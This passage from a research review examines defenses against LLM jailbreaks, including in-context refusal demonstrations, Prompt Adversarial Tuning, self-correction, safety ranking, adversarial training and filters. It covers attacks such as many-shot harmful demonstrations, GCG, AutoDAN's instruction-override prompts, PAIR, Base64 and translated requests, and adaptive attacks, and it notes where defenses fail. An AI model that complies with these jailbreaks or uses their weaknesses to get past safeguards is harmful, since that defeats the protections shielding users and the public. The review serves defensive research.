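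However, the theorem assumes that λ is above zero. If training had removed the behavior altogether, ln(1/λ) would be infinite and no number of demonstrations would bring it back. So the evidence that the behavior survives has to come from the experiments, in which a few demonstrations do bring it back. The theorem only helps explain how so few can be enough.

The argument also assumes that training can't change how a model responds to the demonstrations themselves. A developer could train a model to keep refusing after a series of harmful demonstrations, and that model would no longer update its odds as the theorem requires. There is some evidence that this helps. Chen and colleagues compared two training methods aimed at attacks spread over a conversation, MTSA and MUSE. These lowered the success rate of an attack with 32 harmful demonstrations on Llama-3.1-8B from 63.5% to 28% and 25%,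 respectively. Those rates are still high, but they are much lower than ICD's 55%. The fragility argument is therefore stronger against training that mostly teaches refusal of bare requests than against alignment training in general.

### Do real models behave like the mixture?

Zhang and colleagues adopted the same mixture and tried to test it, noting that earlier versions lacked direct empirical validation. They collected the internal activations of Qwen3-VL-8B under different sets of demonstrations and fitted statistical models with one to four clusters. Two clusters gave the best fit after a penalty for complexity. This matches the mixture's prediction but is weak support for it, because some prompts contained harmful demonstrations and others contained safe ones. Two kinds of prompt could produce two clusters even in a model with no separate harmful component.

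Their experiments with mixed prompts are a better test. If harmful and benign demonstrations carry equal evidence, the mixture model predicts fewer harmful responses with two harmful and six benign demonstrations than with none. The rates were about the same. On Qwen3-VL-8B with text attacks, the success rate was 25.8% with the mixed prompt and 21.5% with no demonstrations, and on GPT-5.4 it was 12.2% and 10.8%. Either a benign demonstration carries much less evidence than a harmful one, or the safe component itself answers some harmful requests, which would set a minimum success rate that no demonstration can lower. Both possibilities would limit how well ICD can work.

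The clearest failure concerns order. In the mixture, the evidence from each demonstration multiplies, and a product doesn't depend on the order of its factors. A refusal should therefore do as much good at the start of a prompt as in the middle. Chen and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 32 harmful demonstrations and one refusal, and moved the refusal around:

| Position of the refusal | Attack success rate |
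|---|---|
| No refusal | 63.5% |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0% |
| Middle of the harmful demonstrations | 42.5% |
| End, after the harmful request | 4.2% |

The 15.5-point gap between the start and the middle contradicts the theorem, and the gap was slightly larger on a second set of requests. Wei, Wang and colleagues had suggested placing refusals later in the prompt, although their theorem gives no reason to.

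The 4.2% is the most striking figure, but it is not a test of the theorem, which assumes that the harmful request comes last. The rate may be low simply because the final text before the response has the most influence. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, putting a refusal last raised the rate of unnecessary refusals only from 9.0% to 9.2%. Chen and colleagues turned this placement into a defense called SafeEnd. The attacks in their main comparison all predate SafeEnd, so the low rate may not hold against an attacker who knows what the developer will add.

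The theorem is better at explaining ICD's poor results in that study. Chen and colleagues tested ICD with ten refusals against 32 harmful demonstrations. If one refusal carries as much evidence as one harmful demonstration, the harmful demonstrations should easily outweigh the refusals, and they did.

Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that accumulated evidence matters but its placement in time does not. When they spread the same demonstrations over several turns of a conversation, attack success still rose with the number of harmful demonstrations. This doesn't conflict with the result on order, because the experiment changed how the demonstrations were divided up without moving a refusal.

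Example refusals can also interact with the rest of the prompt. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a separate team at Peking University led by Yanshu Wang combined demonstrations with two kinds of safety instruction. When the instruction gave the model a role, such as a safe assistant, demonstrations raised the share of safe responses by 2 points on average. When it set a task, such as producing safe responses, they lowered the share by 6.6 points on average and by 21.2 at worst. The team attributes this drop to demonstrations drawing attention away from the task instruction. In the mixture, a safe demonstration can never do harm, so a developer who relied on the theorem alone would not expect the drop.

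### Does the defense make models less useful?

Wei, Wang and colleagues found that ICD did not reduce the quality of GPT-4's answers. The model's score on MT-bench, which grades answers in short conversations on a ten-point scale, rose from 8.89 to 9.24. A year later, Mo and colleagues reported that ICD lowered GPT-4's MT-bench score from 9.32 to 6.67 and its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 78.8% to 70.5%. The two papers share several authors, including Yisen Wang.

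The later paper used ICD as a competitor to the group's new method, Prompt Adversarial Tuning, but that alone wouldn't explain so large a gap. In the same comparison, a written reminder to put safety first did even worse on GPT-4, with an MT-bench score of 6.28. On Vicuna, ICD lowered the score only slightly, from 6.55 to 6.43. The way the team ran the defenses on OpenAI's models may have hurt the scores.

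The outside tests are closer to the earlier result. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o's MT-bench score fell from 9.2 to 9.0 with ten refusals in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B's average on a set of ordinary tasks fell from 72.1 to 71.6. The usual drop in performance from ICD is probably small, though a developer would be wise to measure it on their own model.

### Other explanations for the fragility

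The mixture does not specify what happens inside the network. Chen and colleagues tracked the activation for one harmful request as they added harmful demonstrations before it. With one demonstration, the activation lay among those for other harmful prompts. It moved steadily away from them with 2, 4 and 8 demonstrations, and with 16 it lay among those for harmless prompts. This suggests that the model gradually stops representing the request as harmful. In the mixture, by contrast, the request looks the same and only the choice of response changes.

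They interpret the drift as temporary fine-tuning, in which reading harmful demonstrations has about the same effect as training on them. They show mathematically that a small training step would move the activations in a matching direction, but they take the idea that reading a prompt acts like a training step from earlier work. The drift itself is better supported than this interpretation.

Wang, Yang and colleagues cite another explanation from earlier research, that alignment is often superficial and affects only the first few tokens of a response. A language model chooses each token based on the ones before it. If training has mainly taught it to open with an apology, any prompt that changes the opening leaves the rest of the response largely unprotected. Demonstrations could plausibly do this, since they show the model how responses in this conversation begin. The remedy would be to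 train models to return to a refusal partway through a harmful response, which would change more than the single number λ.

Afonin (2026) studies a related problem, emergent misalignment, in which narrow examples of bad behavior lead a model to behave badly on unrelated questions, and attributes it to a conflict between safety and following the context. With 16 examples in the prompt, between 1% and 24% of answers were misaligned, depending on the model and subject. Telling the model to put safety first lowered the rate, and telling it to put the context first raised it. If this is right, some of the fragility comes from the ability to follow context, which developers want because a model that ignored its context would be much less useful.

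### Are newer models more resistant?

Larger and more recent models resist plain harmful demonstrations better in some tests. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 32 demonstrations succeeded about 10% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against 63.5% on Llama-3.1-8B. Even 256 demonstrations succeeded only 12.1% of the time on DeepSeek-V3. But gradual escalation succeeded every time on GPT-4o for one set of requests, so resistance to one kind of context doesn't carry over to another. Afonin found that larger models were typically more susceptible, and Wang, Yang and colleagues found that models were more vulnerable when they reasoned before responding.

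Zhang and colleagues tested more recent models, using demonstrations they had altered to strengthen the attack. Twelve of these in text form raised the success rate from 10.8% to 46.9% on GPT-5.4 and from 19.3% to 50.5% on Gemini 3.5, both commercial models. On Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, the rate started higher, at 37.0%, and rose by a similar amount, to 71.6%.

This is roughly what the fragility argument predicts if alignment training lowers λ and leaves Δ unchanged. If the success rate approximates the weight on the harmful component, the twelve demonstrations raised the log-odds by about 2.0 on GPT-5.4 and 1.5 on each of the other two models. That is between 0.12 and 0.17 per demonstration, far below the Δ of 2 in the worked example. At that rate, an attacker would need 14 to 19 extra demonstrations to offset a tenfold improvement in safety, instead of the one needed in the example.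 The number needed still grows only with the logarithm of the improvement, but real models seem considerably less fragile than the example implies.

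## Can a defense be optimized into the prompt, or can a model correct itself?

In-Context Defense (ICD) relies on refusals that a developer picks by hand. Adversarial training would use simulated attacks instead. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues call this "somewhat impractical and ineffective" for language models because of the huge number of parameters and amount of data. The group's next defense still pitted attacks against defenses, but it optimized the prompt instead of the model's weights.

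### How does Prompt Adversarial Tuning work?

Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT) optimizes a short prefix, which the developer then attaches to every user prompt. Mo and colleagues used a prefix of 15 tokens. They trained it on 25 harmful requests, along with ordinary questions that people had typed into the search engine Bing. In each of 100 rounds, the program

1. updates a simulated attack, so that the model becomes more likely to comply with the harmful requests despite the current prefix;
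2. tries 512 variants of the prefix, each with one token replaced;
3. keeps the variant with the lowest loss.

For a prefix p and the current simulated attack a, the loss is

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{benign}}(p)+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{refusal}}(p,a)$$

The first term is low when the model is likely to answer ordinary questions correctly, and the second is low when it is likely to refuse the attacked requests. The constant α sets the weight of usefulness relative to safety. Suppose one prefix has a benign loss of 1.0 and a refusal loss of 0.5, while another has 0.6 and 1.2. With α = 0.2, the first prefix has the lower total loss, 0.60 compared with 1.08. With α = 0.8, the second does, 0.72 compared with 0.90. In the team's tests, a smaller α made the model harder to jailbreak but less useful.

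Mo and colleagues call the method "min-min optimization". In adversarial training for images, the attacker tries to raise the same loss that the trainer tries to lower. In PAT, each side lowers its own loss. The attack's loss is low when the model starts to comply, and the prefix's loss is low when the model refuses attacked requests and still answers ordinary ones. These goals conflict but are not exact opposites, because a model can also respond without matching either the scripted compliance or the scripted refusal.

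The results were better than ICD's on all four models. The success rates below are averages over five attacks, and MMLU is a broad test of knowledge.

| Model | Success, no defense | Success, ICD | Success, PAT | MMLU, no defense | MMLU, PAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 70.8% | 16.8% | 1.8% | 51.2 | 50.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 50.5 | 50.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.2% | 6.2% | 2.6% | 64.6 | 60.8 |
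| GPT-4 | 15.2% | 5.4% | 0.8% | 78.8 | 77.3 |

OpenAI keeps the weights of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 private, so the team trained a prefix on two sizes of Vicuna and attached it to the OpenAI models unchanged. It also worked against some attacks unlike the simulated one. When harmful requests were in Base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits, PAT cut their success rate on GPT-3.5 from 32% to 2%, while ICD cut it only to 27%. The prefix is gibberish rather than English, and Mo and colleagues conjecture that this helps it work across languages and encodings. On Llama-2, though, PAT only tied with SafeDecoding, which shifts the model's token probabilities towards safe responses.

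The scoring rules make attack success rates near zero easier to reach. For PAIR and the similar attack TAP, only a perfect 10 from a GPT-4 judge counted as a success. For the other attacks, any response containing a phrase from a fixed list counted as safe, and the list includes "Hello" and "It seems". The training requests also came from the same collection as the test requests, AdvBench. The same scoring applied to the undefended models, so most of the drop is probably real, but the difference between 1% and 5% doesn't mean much.

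### Should a defense work when the attacker knows about it?

The figures above come from attackers who don't know about the prefix. Mo and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, giving the attacker the model's weights as well. On Vicuna, the success rates were:

| Attack | No defense | PAT | PAT, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 92% | 1% | 23% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 5% | 37% |
| PAIR | 79% | 1% | 21% |
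| TAP | 55% | 2% | 18% |

Mo and colleagues don't regard the last column as the main test. They argue that the developer of a language model can monitor inputs and outputs, change prompts before the model receives them, and keep the weights and the defense secret. They call robustness to a fully informed attacker "an ideal goal rather than a practical one". Many attackers are indeed not fully informed. Someone who copies a jailbreak from a forum and pastes it into a commercial chatbot, for example, has neither the weights nor the prefix.

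The opposing view is that a defense has to be judged by adaptive attacks, because attackers choose their methods after the defender does. The record of failed image defenses supports this view. So does 2025 work on language models, in which researchers redesigned attacks around published defenses and broke most of the defenses they tested.

Keeping the prefix secret is also a weak way to protect PAT. A single leak would expose every service that uses the same prefix, and anyone who downloads an open model can leave the prefix out. PAIR and TAP need only a model's responses, so any user of a public service can run them without knowing the prefix. If PAT's low attack success rates against PAIR and TAP came from testing prompts developed on the unprotected model, hiding the prefix would not keep those rates low.

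PAT still cut the success rate of adaptive attacks by half to three quarters, so it has some value even against informed attackers. But a developer preparing for a determined attacker should plan around success rates of 18% to 37%, and those figures cover only the adaptive attacks the team tried.

### Can a model learn from its own assessments?

A PAT prefix is the same for every request. In self-correction, the model assesses its own response and then responds again, so the extra context depends on what it first wrote. In *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) ask how this could work.

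An ICD prompt contains only good responses for the model to imitate, but a self-correction prompt may also contain bad ones, each with an assessment, so the model has to work out which to follow. Alignment training often uses the same kind of data, ranked responses, to change a model's weights. Wang and colleagues prove that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can do something equivalent using only the prompt.

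Their proof replaces language with a much simpler task. The request is a list of numbers x of length one, the correct response is a fixed linear function of x, and the model's current guess is Wx. If response y₁ has a better assessment than y₂, the ranking loss is

$$L(W)=-\log\frac{e^{-\|Wx-y_1\|^2}}{e^{-\|Wx-y_1\|^2}+e^{-\|Wx-y_2\|^2}}$$

This is low when the guess is closer to y₁ than to y₂. One gradient step of size η changes the guess to

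$$Wx+2\eta\,\beta_2\,(y_1-y_2)$$

where β₂ is the second response's share of the denominator in the loss. The guess moves in the direction that leads from the worse response to the better one, and it moves further if it started near the worse one. For example, let the better response be 3, the worse one 1, and η = 0.1. A guess of 2 moves to 2.2, whereas a guess of 1.5 moves to about 1.85.

Wang and colleagues show how to set a transformer's weights so that its ordinary computation takes this step. Each part of the network has a job:

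- Softmax attention, which can put almost all its weight on one item, selects the response with the best assessment.
- A second attention head computes the weighted average of the responses that the gradient also requires.
- With more than two responses, each layer uses three heads. A feed-forward network, which processes each item separately, then masks the response just used so that the next layer can find the next best.
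- Ranking N responses takes N − 1 layers in this construction.

The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training on ordinary text produces them or that a chatbot revising an essay does anything similar.

The team's synthetic experiments show that a transformer can at least learn the task when trained to do it. The team trained small networks on prompts with up to 20 scored responses. With enough responses in the prompt, a 20-layer network did slightly better than explicit gradient descent. Networks with a simpler, linear form of attention or no feed-forward part mostly failed. Five layers were far too few, and going beyond 15 helped little. Networks with three, four or six heads did about equally well, while one head did badly, which fits the construction. But each head had a fixed size, so the one-head network also had only a third of the three-head network's attention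 capacity. Replacing some of the scores with random numbers increased the error, as the theory predicts.

### Does self-correction stop jailbreaks?

Wang and colleagues turned the idea into a defense called Checking as Context (CaC). After the model's first response, the system asks the model whether that response is harmful, and then asks for a new one. They tested it on 100 requests from AdvBench. On Vicuna, the attack success rates were:

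| Defense | GCG | Transferred GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 90% | 91% |
| ICD | 4% | 17% | 86% |
| CaC, repeating the request | 2% | 0% | 88% |
| CaC, asking for a revision | 1% | 0% | 29% |

The two versions of CaC differ mainly in their results against AutoDAN, whose prompts tell the model to ignore earlier instructions. (Mo and colleagues tested a different attack with the same name.) If the system repeats the request after the self-assessment, it also repeats this instruction, and the model disregards its assessment. Asking the model to revise its earlier response largely avoids the problem. On Llama-2, CaC brought all three rates down to 0%, but so did ICD and a written safety reminder. All of these attacks predate CaC, so none was designed to mislead the self-assessment.

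The theory predicts that self-correction works only as well as the assessments. For jailbreaks, Wang and colleagues report that these were accurate close to 100% of the time. By default, they asked the model whether this wasn't a harmful, offensive, illegal or improper response that it should not provide. That question invites a yes, so a model that agreed with everything would look accurate on harmful responses. But a neutral question worked almost as well, so the leading wording probably accounts for little of the result.

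It is less clear that gradient steps on a ranking loss explain the success. Once a model has written that its own response was harmful, the prompt contains strong evidence that a refusal should come next, so the mixture account of ICD would also predict more refusals, without any ranking.

Models often judge themselves less well on other tasks. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which self-correction without outside feedback did not really improve reasoning or planning. In their own tests on BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, Vicuna gained more from self-correction in the categories where it assessed itself more accurately. Models benefited from up to three rounds of revision when they were given correct assessments, but got worse after about one round when they relied on their own. A model with 1.8 billion parameters failed to improve even with correct assessments.

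### Choosing the safest of several responses

A developer can look for signs of harm in a model's activations instead of prompting the model for a judgment. *Advancing LLM Safe Alignment with Safety Representation Ranking* (Du, Wei and colleagues, 2025), with Yisen Wang as corresponding author, proposes a way to do this without changing how the model generates text. In Safety Representation Ranking (SRR), the model writes several candidate responses. A small ranking network, with under 5 million parameters, takes the model's activations for the request and for each candidate from a layer about a quarter of the way through the model. It scores each candidate by how closely the candidate's processed activations match those of the request, and the system returns the highest-scoring candidate. Training teaches the ranker to score safe responses above harmful ones.

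The ranker was good at picking the safe response from a prepared pair but much worse at choosing among responses a model had just produced.

| Test set | Correct choice from a prepared pair | Safe in live use, without SRR | Safe in live use, with SRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 88.1% | 68.5% | 73.3% |
| SorryBench | 87.9% | 65.3% | 76.7% |
| JailbreakBench | 90.3% | 24.6% | 39.0% |

Guessing would get half of the prepared pairs right, and the competing method, a ranker based on the old and small GPT-2, scored between 45% and 62%, so beating it is weak evidence for SRR. In Du and colleagues' test of live use, SRR did better than returning the model's most likely response, but most of the responses it chose on JailbreakBench were still unsafe, and no ranker can return a safe response if every candidate is harmful.

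The training data may explain part of the gap. Du and colleagues generated harmful responses with harmful demonstrations and safe ones with ICD, then filtered both by keywords such as "Sorry" for safe and "sure" for harmful. A ranker could do well on such pairs by recognizing refusals, without learning much about harm. On BBQ, where a biased answer doesn't look like compliance with a harmful request, accuracy was 52.5%, barely above chance.

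One clear advantage of SRR over PAT and ICD is that it hardly affects ordinary work. When the ranker chose among ten responses, Qwen2.5-7B solved between 68.5% and 69.1% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 68.7% without the ranker. The drawback is that the model has to generate the extra responses.

### Is adversarial training of language models still impractical?

Much of the computation in adversarial training goes into searching for jailbreaks in text, where a program has to try many combinations of tokens. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) describes the usual way to avoid this search. The model converts each token into a vector of numbers called an embedding. A training program can use projected gradient descent, as researchers do with images, to shift these numbers slightly in the direction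 that makes a harmful response more likely. The altered embeddings need not correspond to any real text.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that models trained with the method that needs less compute can resist elaborate attacks but still comply with a harmful request written in the past tense or in another language. They attribute this to training sets that contain too few ways of asking for the same thing. Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), uses a second language model to write many varied prompts for each harmful behavior, then applies the embedding attack to those prompts.

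Hu and colleagues tested each model with five attacks and counted a request as broken if any attack succeeded. They also measured compliance on XSTest to check for unnecessary refusals.

| Model | Training | Broken by at least one attack | Compliance on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original model | 100% | 66% |
| Llama-3-8B | Embedding attacks only | 88% | 46% |
| Llama-3-8B | Text and embedding attacks | 77% | 46% |
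| Llama-3-8B | DAT | 36% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Original model | 100% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Embedding attacks only | 93% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Text and embedding attacks | 75% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DAT | 18% | 46% |

This way of scoring makes a large difference. On Llama-3-8B, four of the attacks succeeded at most 13% of the time against the model trained only on embedding attacks, but the fifth succeeded 88% of the time. Without the fifth, this older training method would have looked nearly as good as DAT. However, the fifth attack generates its prompts with the same technique that DAT uses for its training data, which gives DAT an advantage, and its lead might be smaller against a new kind of attack.

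Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, found that DAT still mostly teaches a model how to begin a refusal. If the first few words of a response already comply, a DAT-trained model often keeps complying or produces broken text. In their method, the model responds to an attacked request while a frozen copy of it receives the same request without the attack. At each token of a harmful response, training moves the model towards what the copy would write next. This teaches the model to stop complying partway through a response. Akhondzadeh and colleagues report lower attack success than DAT on two models, but also more unnecessary refusals.

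Other recent work tries to make the simulated attacks more varied or the training more efficient. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that existing methods simulate too narrow a range of harmful behavior, and generate attacks without a fixed target response. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, give harder examples more weight, an idea related to MART's treatment of misclassified images. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) presents a version that avoids updating all of a model's weights, but it has so far been tested only on models that classify text, not on models that generate it.

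"Impractical" is therefore out of date for models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. These are small by current standards, though, and Zhang, Birrell and colleagues still describe existing approaches as expensive and hard to scale. "Ineffective" is now too strong. DAT's 18% and 36% are counted more strictly than PAT's results under adaptive attack, because they include a success by any of five attacks, while PAT's figures are for one attack at a time. The models and attacks also differ, so the figures don't show which approach is better. The main drawback of training the weights now seems to be that the models refuse many more harmless requests.

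### How well do separate filters work?

Developers can also use a separate classifier to block harmful prompts or responses without changing the model. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested five defenses against 13 attacks on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They list PAT in their survey but did not test it. The most effective defense was Hidden State Guard, a filter that, like SRR, uses internal activations. For 11 of the 13 attacks, it blocked at least 96% of otherwise successful attempts on both models. LlamaGuard, a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, was far less consistent. On Llama-3-8B, it blocked every otherwise successful attempt from one optimized attack but none from PAIR.

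Filters avoid retraining the model and can protect several models at once, but they miss some of the same attacks that alignment training misses. Hidden State Guard cut the successes of an attack that builds up over a conversation by only 32% to 46%, and those of requests translated into other languages by 20% to 49%. Xu and colleagues found that CircuitBreaker, which retrains the model itself, did better than Hidden State Guard against the translated requests on both models, cutting successes by 86% and 78%. Against the conversational attack, it did better on Mistral (63% compared with 32%) but worse on Llama (24% compared with 46%).
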